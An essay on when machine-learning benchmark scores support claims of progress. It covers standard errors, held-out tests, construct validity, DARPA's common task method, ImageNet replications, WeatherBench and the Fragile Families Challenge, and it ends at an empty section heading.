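# When benchmarks can measure progress, and why the goal itself is hard to formulate

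## What a benchmark is, and what a claim of progress adds

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The items may be photographs to label, sentences to translate, programming problems or exam questions. Benchmarks spread through the field in the late 1980s, and researchers still judge a new method largely by whether it beats the best earlier score. Chief executives also quote the scores to shareholders, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

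A benchmark stands in for a target people care about, such as better translation, more reliable diagnosis, or an AI system that does what its users intend. Hardly anyone cares about the test items themselves. A rising score amounts to progress only if the score and the target improve together, and researchers disagree about how well anyone must understand the target before relying on this. Some targets are hard to state. The main example is AI alignment, the aim that an AI system does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check. Reading handwritten digits is a target that is easy to state, so it shows most clearly how a benchmark works.

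### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four components: a learning problem, which fixes what a system has to predict; a dataset, split into training and evaluation portions; a metric, which turns the system's answers into a score; and a public leaderboard, which ranks the systems. Its example is MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digit images. The learning problem is to name the digit, from zero to nine, in a greyscale image. According to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), the usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that the system names correctly, or equivalently the error rate.

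Yann LeCun, one of the creators of MNIST, kept the leaderboard on his website. In February 1999 it had 28 entries, from a simple linear classifier with 12.0% error to a combination of small neural networks with 0.7%. Current methods reach about 0.13% error, or 13 wrong digits out of 10,000, and researchers now regard the problem as solved.

The benchmark depends mostly on the split between training and test images. Builders may use the training images however they like, but they may use the test images only for scoring. A program that memorised all 60,000 training digits would score perfectly on them but might be useless at reading the digits on a new envelope. Only a held-out test set (items kept away from the system while its builders work on it) would show whether the program can read digits it hasn't memorised.

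LeCun and his colleagues also had to decide whose handwriting to use in MNIST's test set. Their source, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had taken its training digits from about two thousand Census Bureau employees and its test digits from five hundred high school students. A bad score on that data could mean that a program had learned poorly, or only that the students wrote differently from the employees. LeCun's team mixed the two groups before splitting the data, so that a score would reflect learning alone. This was sensible, but it also determined what the benchmark measures. An MNIST score doesn't measure how well a program reads digits written by a group absent from its training data.

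### From a score to an error rate

A score describes performance on particular items, and nobody needs those items read again. The interest is in new ones. Statisticians therefore separate two quantities. The empirical error is the average over the n test items:

empirical error = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the system, xᵢ is the i-th test image, yᵢ its correct label, and the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error is the average over the whole population from which the items came:

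expected error = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

where X and Y are an image and its label drawn at random from that population. Nobody can observe the expected error directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the empirical error is a good estimate of it.

One condition is that the test data are independent of the system. Contamination, where test items or their answers appear in the training data, breaks this condition. It is hard to rule out for language models, because they are trained on huge crawls of the web and whoever runs the test usually cannot know what the training data contained. Reusing a test set also erodes its independence, though more slowly. For decades, researchers tried many designs on the MNIST test digits and kept whichever scored best, which can tune a system to those digits without training on them. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) checked the effect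 of this reuse. The original MNIST test set had 60,000 digits, but its creators had distributed only 10,000, so Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000, which no one had tuned a system against. In their results, which they describe as limited, error rates on the new digits differed slightly from those on the original ones, but the systems ranked in broadly the same order.

Another condition is that the items are drawn independently from the same distribution. No one can test this directly. Even MNIST meets it only roughly, since digits written by the same person resemble each other. For a set of exam questions, the population itself is somewhat hypothetical. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks the reader to suppose that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population".

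The remaining condition is that there are enough items, and here one can calculate. If a system gets a fraction p of n items right, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the chance variation in it, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and for the difference between two independent scores it is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Suppose that system A scores 90% and system B 91% on the same number of items. With 1,000 items, the standard errors are 0.95 and 0.90 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for B's lead (the lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −1.6 to +3.6 points. Two equally good systems would show a gap of a point or more in over four out of ten such tests, so the result gives almost no reason to prefer B. With 50,000 items, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.19 points and the interval runs from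 0.6 to 1.4. Now B really is ahead. The price is steep, because the error shrinks only with the square root of n: fifty times the items buy about seven times the precision.

By the same calculation, the top entries on the 1999 leaderboard are too close to rank reliably. The best entry had 0.7% error and the runners-up 0.8%, which is 70 wrong digits against 80, and the standard error of that difference is about 12 digits.

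This treats the two scores as independent, which is too pessimistic when both systems answer the same questions. Systems tend to stumble over the same hard items, and an analyst who compares them item by item can cancel out that shared difficulty. Miller's formula for the paired comparison is

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

with r the correlation between the two systems' item scores. Take the 90% and 91% systems again, on 5,000 items. Without pairing, the standard error is 0.59 points and the lead of one point is inconclusive. If r is 0.5, pairing brings it down to 0.41 and the lead becomes significant. Yadav and Bottou credit this effect for the stable order of systems on their recovered digits.

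Other complications make a score less certain than it looks. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, a reading test with such groups of questions, Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 points when he ignored the grouping and 1.34 when he allowed for it. Many well-known tests are also small. HumanEval, a standard programming test, has 164 problems, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error at 4 points for the score of a model that solves half of them. Unless two models near that level are compared question by question, their scores would have to differ by almost 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant.

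This mathematics is not new, but much of the field ignores it. Barocas and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers rarely run the significance tests needed to claim that they have beaten a rival. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, still describes reporting scores without error bars as the norm. When error bars are reported, they may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines for language models understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%. A careful analyst can fix these faults and, with enough test items, estimate the expected error about as precisely as anyone could want.

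### Tasks in words and tasks in examples

Even a precise estimate of the expected error covers only one population of items, which may not be the right one. David Schlangen, a computational linguist at the University of Potsdam, points out in *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019) that researchers specify a task in two ways. They describe it in words, such as "translate this sentence", relying on an idea of translation that exists outside the benchmark. He calls this the intensional description. They also give a list of examples, each pairing an input with a correct output, which he calls the extensional description. A system is given only the list, and researchers assume that every pair on it is a case of what the words describe.

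To build a benchmark, someone has to operationalise the task, that is, turn an abstract description into concrete items and a metric, and this can go wrong. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) uses the example of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators cannot work with the word "entailment", so they are asked something like whether a situation that sentence A describes well is one that sentence B could normally describe too. The benchmark's items then record their answers to that question.

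He distinguishes verifying a dataset, which means checking that each pair is correct, from validating it, which means arguing that the pairs together represent the task. A dataset can be verified without being valid. His example is a collection of giraffe photographs with accurate captions, which represents the task of describing images of giraffes well but the general task of describing images poorly.

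Researchers can also check a benchmark experimentally, by hiding something the task should require and seeing whether a system still succeeds. This check exposed a flaw in a prominent benchmark for visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about pictures. Soon after the first large dataset appeared in 2015, researchers found that programs with no access to the pictures scored competitively, because the wording of the questions gave away so many answers. The scores on that dataset were real, but a good part of what they measured was guessing from text. Another group then built a dataset with less of this bias.

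Even for handwritten digits, a benchmark covers less than the name of its task suggests. "Read handwritten digits" includes smudged digits, digits on lined paper and the crossed sevens of continental Europe, while MNIST contains digits written by Americans, scaled and centred in advance. The US Postal Service also released a digit dataset, which Barocas and colleagues describe as quite a bit harder, with a non-negligible share of images that people cannot read either. The two datasets give different error rates for the same named task, and neither is the error rate for reading digits in general. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about photographs, arguing that "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" cannot be true or false because the number depends so heavily on which images one draws.

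### What "progress" can mean

When a laboratory announces progress on a benchmark, it may be making any of three claims: that its system scores higher and would keep its lead on new items from the same source, that the system is better at the task as people describe it in words, or that the world now has more of the benefit people wanted from the task. Laboratories tend to move from one claim to the next without saying so.

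Statistics supports the claim about the score and stops there. Imagine a million giraffe photographs, sampled independently, that no system has ever seen. All three conditions hold, the standard error is negligible, and the leading system is beyond doubt the best at captioning giraffes. The conditions mention the system, the items and the population of items; the task in words appears in none of them, so no number of further giraffes can bear on it. Miller writes that his super-population lets one study the underlying skill behind the questions. That is right only if the imagined population matches the skill, and his formulas cannot settle whether it does. (He says openly that he takes no position on the merits of particular benchmarks.)

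A claim of greater skill needs a different kind of evidence. Schlangen suggests collecting a second dataset that operationalises the same task differently, and testing whether a model trained on the original also does well on it. Models do fail this test. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* starts from the observation that new methods often disappoint on datasets similar to those in their own papers. But deciding whether the second dataset is an instance of the same task requires going back to the task's verbal description. If someone doubts that photographs of giraffes are representative of the captioning task, good captions for photographs of zebras would not resolve that doubt.

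Skill can also grow without making anyone better off. Suppose a bank wants a machine to read the amounts on cheques. One program misreads 70 digits in 10,000 and never flags a reading as uncertain. Another misreads 80 but flags 75 of those, along with a few hundred correct readings, for a clerk to check. The leaderboard ranks the first program higher, but the bank should probably buy the second, because only five of its errors go unflagged. The metric counts all errors equally, while for the bank an unflagged error is worse than a flagged one. Freiesleben and Zezulka add requirements as the claim grows, and before a score can guide a decision about use, they ask that the metric reflect what matters to the people deciding. Schlangen says more bluntly that progress in modelling a task is worth only as much as the task.

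With digits these gaps are easy to close. Anyone who can read knows what a seven is and can check the list of examples against the words, and a bank knows what a misread cheque costs. With reasoning, fairness or alignment, people disagree about what the words mean, so they have much less to check the examples against. Researchers disagree about how much must be known about a target before a higher score is good evidence of greater skill, or of more of what people wanted. Some think very little is needed so long as everyone competes on the same hidden test, others ask for an explicit or even formal definition, and some think it is too early for an alignment benchmark.

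## The view that a shared task and a hidden test are enough

Some researchers think the goal does not have to be defined very carefully, as long as everyone works on the same task with the same training data and is ranked on a held-out test. Researchers worked this way long before anyone had a theory of why it should work. An American funding agency did much to establish the practice, after paying for too many projects that fell short of their promises.

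### DARPA's common tasks

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was one of the main sponsors of early AI. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work it supported, asked students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Freiesleben and Zezulka give this as an example of how far the results fell short of the promises.

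Speech recognition and machine translation had the same trouble. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of an IBM speech researcher, describes how John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, brought most American work in both fields to a halt. A committee led by Pierce persuaded the government in 1966 to stop funding machine translation, and a letter he published in 1969 did even more damage to speech recognition. Pierce complained that a typical researcher had an inspiration, built an elaborate system and watched it fail for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". He thought that a machine able to take general dictation would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English, so engineers should wait for the science.

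Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, where his group compared algorithms on fixed training and test data, using a metric that a computer could calculate. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA and adopted the idea, but he made whole research groups compete on the same data and metric. Liberman calls this the common task method. At first, DARPA seems to have mainly wanted to convince sceptics that nobody would fool it again. Many researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

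A score could settle arguments that theory could not, because people who disagreed about language could still count the wrong words in a transcript. Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that no statistical model could separate a grammatical nonsense sentence from an ungrammatical one, since neither had ever occurred in English. Many AI researchers held that intelligence was a kind of applied logic, while Jelinek's side counted words and estimated probabilities. DARPA ran its first speech benchmark in 1987, and according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the most advanced AI methods failed to beat statistical ones that people considered "dumb". The test data was hidden, so a system that worked only on sentences its builders had picked for a demonstration would fail on the rest.

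Liberman credits the method with making the field easier to enter, giving researchers shared goals, and producing evidence of gradual progress that justified stable funding for decades. Quanta Magazine, by contrast, reports that the poor result of 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI funding. Liberman says DARPA's spending on language technology grew, so the two accounts are consistent only if the slump mostly affected the approaches that had lost. The Linguistic Data Consortium started in 1992 to share data because researchers could not get enough of it, according to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman, Cho and colleagues, 2022). The statistician David Donoho later wrote that, of all the ideas in machine learning and data science, the shared-task method is the one most neglected in the training of statisticians, a remark repeated in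 *Pre-read*, a set of course notes on benchmarks.

By 2010 speech recognition and machine translation were usable in many applications. Liberman attributes this to a very large number of small improvements, with no major breakthrough. Pierce had expected engineering to follow science, but here the engineering came first and gave linguists new tools. This is good evidence that a field can improve on a task without a theory of it. However, the results of these tasks were easy to check, because anyone who speaks the language can tell whether a transcript is right.

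### Hardt's argument from rankings

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has given the view its current form. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay for the institute, he agrees with the usual complaints about them, including that they invite gaming and narrow research. But he thinks benchmarks worked, even though nobody had a good scientific reason to expect them to.

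Machine-learning researchers made the mistake of putting test sets on the internet for everyone to use, when statisticians wanted them locked away. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and each paper may have involved many more test runs. So the test was often "hidden" only in the sense that people agreed not to train on it.

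The sheer number of tests is not the main problem. Suppose that researchers settle on k systems before anyone sees a score. By a standard bound, with 95% probability all k scores on n test items will lie within

√(ln(40k)/(2n))

of the true accuracies. With 10,000 items this is 1.4 percentage points for a single system and only 2.6 points for 15,000 systems. But researchers don't settle on their systems in advance. They look at the scores and choose what to try next, and then the bound no longer applies. In an extreme case, a builder could submit random answers many times, keep the sets that happened to beat chance, and combine them by majority vote. This would climb the leaderboard without a single look at a picture. By the rules of statistics, then, a decade of competition on one public test set could have produced nothing but scores fitted to that test set.

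Hardt answers that people should have looked at how systems rank rather than at their accuracy scores. A system's accuracy on one dataset is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the ranking of systems carries over surprisingly well. He concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. He repeats the claim in his book, which Princeton University Press published in October 2026.

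### The evidence from ImageNet

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. In its annual challenge, systems sorted pictures into 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds. A system could make five guesses per picture and succeeded if one of them matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about ten percentage points, which set off the rush into deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

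The fall in error could have been real or an effect of reusing the same pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to find out which by rebuilding the test set. Many of the original photographs came from Flickr, so they collected new ones uploaded there at around the same time. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check the labels under the original instructions. Then they ran existing systems on 10,000 of the new pictures. They did the same for CIFAR-10 with 2,000 pictures, using two graduate students in place of the original labellers.

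Counting only each system's first guess, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. With five guesses allowed, the best ImageNet system fell from 96% to 90%, which undid about five years of progress. The order of the systems barely changed, as these first-guess results from Recht and colleagues' ImageNet test show:

| System | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
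| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method without neural networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The shuffle at the top means little, since those systems are within sampling error of each other. Across all the systems, the new accuracies lie close to a straight line:

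new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts: chance in the choice of new pictures, which could account for about one point; adaptivity, the amount by which years of tuning had inflated the original scores; and any systematic difference between the old and new pictures. The later systems dropped least, whereas they should have dropped most if adaptivity were the main cause, because they came after the most tuning. The slope of the line is above 1, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. The remaining explanation is a difference in the pictures. When the team kept only the easiest candidates, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) cites a later study that traced the gap to a statistical bias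 the replication had introduced by accident. The replication team had carefully followed the original recipe, and their test preserved the order of the systems even though it missed the original accuracy by more than ten points.

A rebuilt ImageNet is still ImageNet, so it can't show whether the order holds on other kinds of picture. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues, who took 16 networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on other classification tasks. They describe the order as almost perfectly preserved. (The correlations they give in a footnote, 0.55 overall and 0.86 for large datasets, are too low for that and probably belong to a different part of the experiment.)

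Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt went further in 2024 with ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet's size and number of classes but was otherwise as different as they could make it. A program chose pictures from a noisy web crawl by how well the surrounding captions matched a class, and no human checked the labels. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained six well-known designs on ImageNot from scratch, which tests the designs themselves and not just one trained copy of each. Hardt's group reports in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and that each showed the same relative improvement over the ones before it. Six designs can be ranked in 720 ways, so the match is very unlikely to be luck. But each of the six was a notable advance in its day, and the order of such designs is easier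 to preserve than the order of this month's top ten.

### Why the order might hold

If every system's score drops but the new scores still rise with the old ones along a line, the systems keep the same ranking. The puzzle is why the scores fall on such a line. Part of the reason is presumably that the same pictures are hard for different systems, which also makes paired comparisons much more precise than unpaired ones.

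Bad labels can also do less harm than one would think. Take a task with two possible labels, and suppose an annotator gets each label wrong with probability e, regardless of the picture and of the system under test. A system with true accuracy p scores a point when it and the label are both right, or both wrong, so

measured accuracy = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If e is 10%, a system that is really 90% accurate scores 82%, and one that is really 80% accurate scores 74%. The lead shrinks from ten points to eight, but the better system stays ahead for any e below one half. Hardt's group has proved a stronger result. When annotators are unreliable and the aim is to rank systems, it is best to collect just one label per picture and spend the rest of the budget on labeling more pictures.

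The community's habits may also have limited overfitting. In *Benchmarking Culture*, a summary of a conference talk, Recht argues that machine learning has no foundation beyond evaluation, and that researchers convince each other by sharing data and code. A trick that worked only on one test set would have struggled to spread, because other people would have tried it elsewhere. Hardt mentions that builders often found a promising design on CIFAR-10 and then scaled it up to ImageNet, which amounts to an informal replication. People also mostly refrained from training on the test pictures, though nothing stopped them. This explanation is plausible, but none of the replication studies tested it. They also looked mostly at popular systems, which had already survived this filtering, so they don't show how many overfitted systems the community quietly dropped.

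### Better labels, smaller gains

The argument about noisy labels depends on the label errors being unrelated to the systems tested. Beyer and colleagues found that on ImageNet the errors were related to the systems. Each ImageNet picture has one label, but many pictures show several things. A photograph of a desk may contain a computer, a monitor and a keyboard, and a system that names the monitor is marked wrong if the label is "desktop computer".

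The team had models propose extra labels for the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which most papers use as the test set. Where the models disagreed with the original label, five people judged each proposal. A system's first guess counted as right if it matched any accepted label. Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels was associated with 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the systems, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half, which were generally newer.

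The reason seems to be that the newer systems had learned the labellers' habits. Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a system would match ImageNet's label if it knew every correct label for a picture but had to guess at random which one ImageNet had chosen. For "desktop computer" the figure is about 30%, but two of the leading systems scored 71%. They could only do this by learning which of several correct labels the labelling process tended to produce, which doesn't help in recognising computers. The rebuilt test of Recht and colleagues could easily fail to reveal this, because they had copied the labelling process too.

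Defenders of the view can accept all this. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the rankings stay robust under the new labels even though the gains shrink, and they agree with Salaudeen and Hardt that the ranking is enough to track engineering progress. An engineer choosing between two designs needs to know which is better, and a slope of 0.51 is still positive. The new labels cover 46,837 pictures, so near 90% accuracy even a lead that has shrunk to half a percentage point is about two and a half standard errors, without pairing the two models' results on each picture.

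I think this reply works for the engineer's question, but it gives up more than it may seem to.

A ranking cannot show whether the field gained as much in one five-year period as in the one before, or whether the next point is worth the resources needed to gain it. Measured on the relabelled pictures, a later point of ImageNet progress was worth little more than half as much as an earlier one, and the leaderboard did not show this.

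### What the view depends on now

The claim about rankings also assumes that competitors have comparable training data, as they did for ImageNet. Language models' training data differ from company to company, so one model may rank higher because it saw more material resembling the test. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. His remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. Outsiders can do this only if the developer permits it.

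The systems were also similar in kind and all did one job. Recht and colleagues included methods older than deep learning, but these scored so far below the others that their staying in last place proves little. A language model does many jobs, and the rankings from different tests can conflict. Combining these rankings into one list always involves trade-offs. For example, Hardt points out that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the top models.

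The shared task has weakened. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, find that comparisons between leading models have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where each company highlights a selection of benchmarks. DARPA chose the test for everyone to keep participants honest, and a company that picks its own avoids that check. Recht, whose replication is some of the best evidence for the old system, now expects customers to judge generative AI through their spending, and says no leaderboard will help.

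Even when every condition holds, the claim is only about how systems rank. The best of ten systems may still be unfit for use. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes a benchmark that guides progress from one that certifies readiness, and Hardt's argument supports only the first use.

Hardt writes that the field got away with the old recipe "mostly by sheer luck", and he doesn't claim that it will keep working by itself. He also expects a further problem, because a hidden test needs someone who knows the right answers. As models overtake the people who evaluate them, researchers have begun to use other models as judges, and these tend to be biased towards their own answers. Statistical methods can correct this bias with a few human labels. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels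 would.

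## The view that the target must be defined and each claim argued for

An engineer choosing between two designs needs only a stable ranking, but buyers and regulators usually want to know things like whether a model can reason, whether it is biased, or whether a hospital can safely use it. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmark results can help decide whether a model counts as a systemic risk. Some researchers hold that no score can answer such questions alone. They say someone has to define "reasoning" or "bias", state exactly what the score is supposed to show, and argue that it does show this. The method comes from psychology, where people have been trying to improve intelligence tests for more than a century.

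### Where construct validity comes from

An airline can easily check an aptitude test for applicants by waiting a few years to see whether those with high scores fly better. Psychologists call flying performance a criterion, meaning something they can measure directly. Anxiety and intelligence are constructs, abstract qualities that nobody can observe directly, so psychologists have no such outcome to check a test against, and any second measure of anxiety is another test.

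Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl took up this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct the test is said to measure. They proposed that psychologists write down how the construct relates to other constructs and to observable things, and then test those relations. They called this set of relations a nomological network. For instance, a theory of anxiety might predict that people with high scores sleep badly before an exam. If they sleep soundly, something is wrong with the test or the theory, and the psychologist must work out which. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, quote Cronbach and Meehl's warning that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," which means that the same test can support one conclusion but not another.

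Samuel Messick later broadened construct validity to include whether a test covers its subject and how people are affected when institutions act on the scores. Michael Kane treated validation as an argument in which whoever interprets a score must set out the reasoning from the score to the conclusion, with evidence for each step. On Kane's account, validity is a property of the interpretation, comes in degrees, and can change with new evidence.

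Denny Borsboom and colleagues disagreed in 2004, arguing that validity is a property of the test itself and that a test is valid if the construct causes its scores, much as heat causes the mercury in a thermometer to rise. This standard is harder to meet, because nobody knows whether a language model contains any single thing called reasoning that causes its exam scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane because they want to know what people may infer from benchmark scores and can leave open what exists inside the model.

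### Four steps from a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the argument as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. M(F) and A together must logically imply I. Anyone can satisfy this requirement trivially by assuming that a high score implies the desired conclusion. The hard part is finding assumptions that people can check, and then checking them.

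Their procedure, which they trace to Messick, has four steps. Suppose a hospital wants to claim that the model with the highest score on a medical exam would give its doctors the best advice.

1. Define the inference. "Best advice" has to become something specific, such as the fewest harmful recommendations to doctors on the emergency ward.
2. Specify the conditions under which the score would support it. The exam would have to cover the questions these doctors ask, and the metric would have to count a fatal error as worse than a trivial one.
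3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Constrain the inference to what the evidence supports. The hospital may end up able to say only that the model is the best of those tested at written exam questions.

The conditions fall into five kinds, and each kind supports a different claim:

| Kind of validity | What has to hold | The claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal | The test items are independent of the models, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough | The model would have about the same error or rank on new items from the same source |
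| External | Performance holds up across related problems, datasets and metrics | The model would have about the same error or rank on other relevant benchmarks |
| Content | The items and the metric represent the task as people describe it in words | The model has this error or rank on the task itself |
| Consequential | The metric reflects what matters to the people deciding, and the test resembles the conditions of use | The model is this useful in a particular application |
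| Auxiliary | The models are diverse enough, and the data include everything relevant | The best score is close to the best that anyone could achieve |

Stronger claims generally need more of these conditions, though the order is not strict. Freiesleben and Zezulka applied the procedure to ImageNet and gave up a claim about error rates in image classification, but kept one about rankings. Their other two cases are more revealing because both benchmarks rest on much better theory than ImageNet does.

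### WeatherBench and the forecast people need

WeatherBench compares global weather forecasting systems. Its ERA5 data come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which combines hourly measurements since 1979 with a physical model that fills gaps and corrects errors. The default test uses the most recent year, so the next year's test would expose a system tuned too closely to one year's weather. Meteorological theory guided the choice of what to predict, and the World Meteorological Organization endorses several of the metrics. Freiesleben and Zezulka rate WeatherBench's internal and content validity as high.

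GraphCast, a neural network, was the first machine-learning system to beat the leading operational physical forecast on several of WeatherBench's key metrics. The claim that an electricity company should therefore plan its supply with GraphCast is a claim about usefulness. Good theory about the weather doesn't establish that claim, because the metrics may not measure what matters to the company.

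Squared error, a common metric for forecasts, can favor a forecaster who never predicts a storm over one who always does. Suppose a storm will drop 50 mm of rain on one of two towns, each equally likely, and leave the other dry. One forecaster picks a town and predicts 50 mm there and none in the other. Half the time she is exactly right, and half the time she is wrong about both towns, for a total squared error of 50² + 50² = 5,000, so her average is 2,500. A second forecaster always predicts 25 mm for both towns, so his error is always 25² + 25² = 1,250, half her average.

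Something similar happens with real systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that GraphCast and other high-scoring models often blur their longer-range forecasts to hedge against uncertainty, and that the default metrics often penalise errors on storms and other rare, damaging events too little. A global grid at ERA5's quarter-degree resolution has about a million points, so a storm that covers a hundred of them takes up one ten-thousandth of the grid. A system can miss that storm and still have an excellent average score. The default scores also don't measure whether a forecast is physically possible.

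The electricity company also has needs that the leaderboard doesn't measure. Overestimating sunshine may lead to a blackout, while underestimating it only leaves a surplus, so the company would want a metric that penalizes overestimates more. It also needs an estimate of each forecast's uncertainty, which some competing systems provide but GraphCast does not. And it has to work with live measurements, which are noisier than the cleaned-up data in the benchmark.

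Users can fix most of this, because WeatherBench lets them write their own metrics. But someone has to decide how bad a missed storm is compared with a false alarm, and weather data can't determine that.

### Poor scores in the Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 raises the opposite problem, because the inference came from failure. Researchers had followed more than 4,200 families in large American cities for 15 years and interviewed them six times. Participants in the challenge tried to predict six outcomes for the children and their households at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. They submitted 160 models, ranging from conventional statistics to machine learning, and organisers scored them on unpublished data from the last round of interviews.

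All of them did badly. The metric compares a model's squared error with that of a trivial guess:

score = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always predicting the training average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Even with 15 years of interviews and nearly 13,000 variables, the best scores were only 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had been laid off. A score of 0.19 means that the model's squared error was 19% lower than that of guessing the average, so its typical error was only about 10% smaller.

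The scores are good evidence that these models predict badly from these data. Concluding that people's lives are unpredictable would also require what Freiesleben and Zezulka call auxiliary validity. The best of these models would have to be close to the best possible one, and the data would have to contain everything that matters. Both conditions are doubtful. Four thousand families are few when there are 13,000 variables to sort through, and a larger survey might have allowed better predictions.

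A follow-up study by Lundberg and colleagues in 2024 interviewed 40 of the children and their families, mostly ones whose grades the models had predicted badly, to find out what was missing. Some of the survey's measures were too coarse or contained recording errors. The survey also left out some important facts. For example, one girl did better than predicted because she had strong support outside her immediate family, which the survey had not covered. Other causes were events after the last usable interview, which no earlier survey could have included. Only these events support the idea that lives are unpredictable in principle.

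Other outcomes are also easier to predict. In a 2025 study, Zheng and Cheng reached 0.53 on the same metric when predicting the hourly wages of people in their forties. The families in the challenge were poorer and more marginalised than average, and adolescence is volatile. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore narrow the conclusion to say that predictions of individual life events are likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups, and that simple models with a few variables often do about as well as complex ones.

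This case is also an exception to Hardt's claim that rankings are the main product of benchmarks. When researchers redrew the test data at random, the model that scored best on grades changed more than half the time. The ranking was close to worthless, and the useful result was that every model scored so low.

### Why a test of "general" ability has nothing to sample from

Weather and school grades at least have boundaries, but developers of language models often claim general ability. Deborah Raji and colleagues criticised such claims in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. He walks through rooms of oddly assorted objects until he reaches a door marked "everything else", which leads outside.

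They argue that every dataset is finite and particular, because someone collected its items at a certain time, from certain sources, for certain reasons. If the task is translating English news into German, the builder can work out from that description what to collect, and a critic can point out what is missing. "General language understanding" gives no such guidance, so the builder puts together whatever tasks are available and calls the result a test of general language understanding. As Freiesleben and Zezulka summarise the argument, only a well-specified task can be turned faithfully into a benchmark, and SuperGLUE, a well-known collection of language tasks, fails this requirement.

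A finite sample can support conclusions about a much larger whole. A pollster can estimate the opinion of a whole country from a thousand voters because there is a list of voters to draw them from. No such list of tasks exists for general ability. Adding fifty tasks to a benchmark widens its coverage, but nobody can say what share of tasks is still missing or whether the fifty were typical. A broad collection of tests might still predict how a model does on new tasks. That would be a useful finding about those tasks, and it would need its own evidence.

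DARPA introduced common tasks in the 1980s to get away from grand claims about artificial intelligence. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers now cite benchmark scores to support such claims.

### How often builders define what they measure

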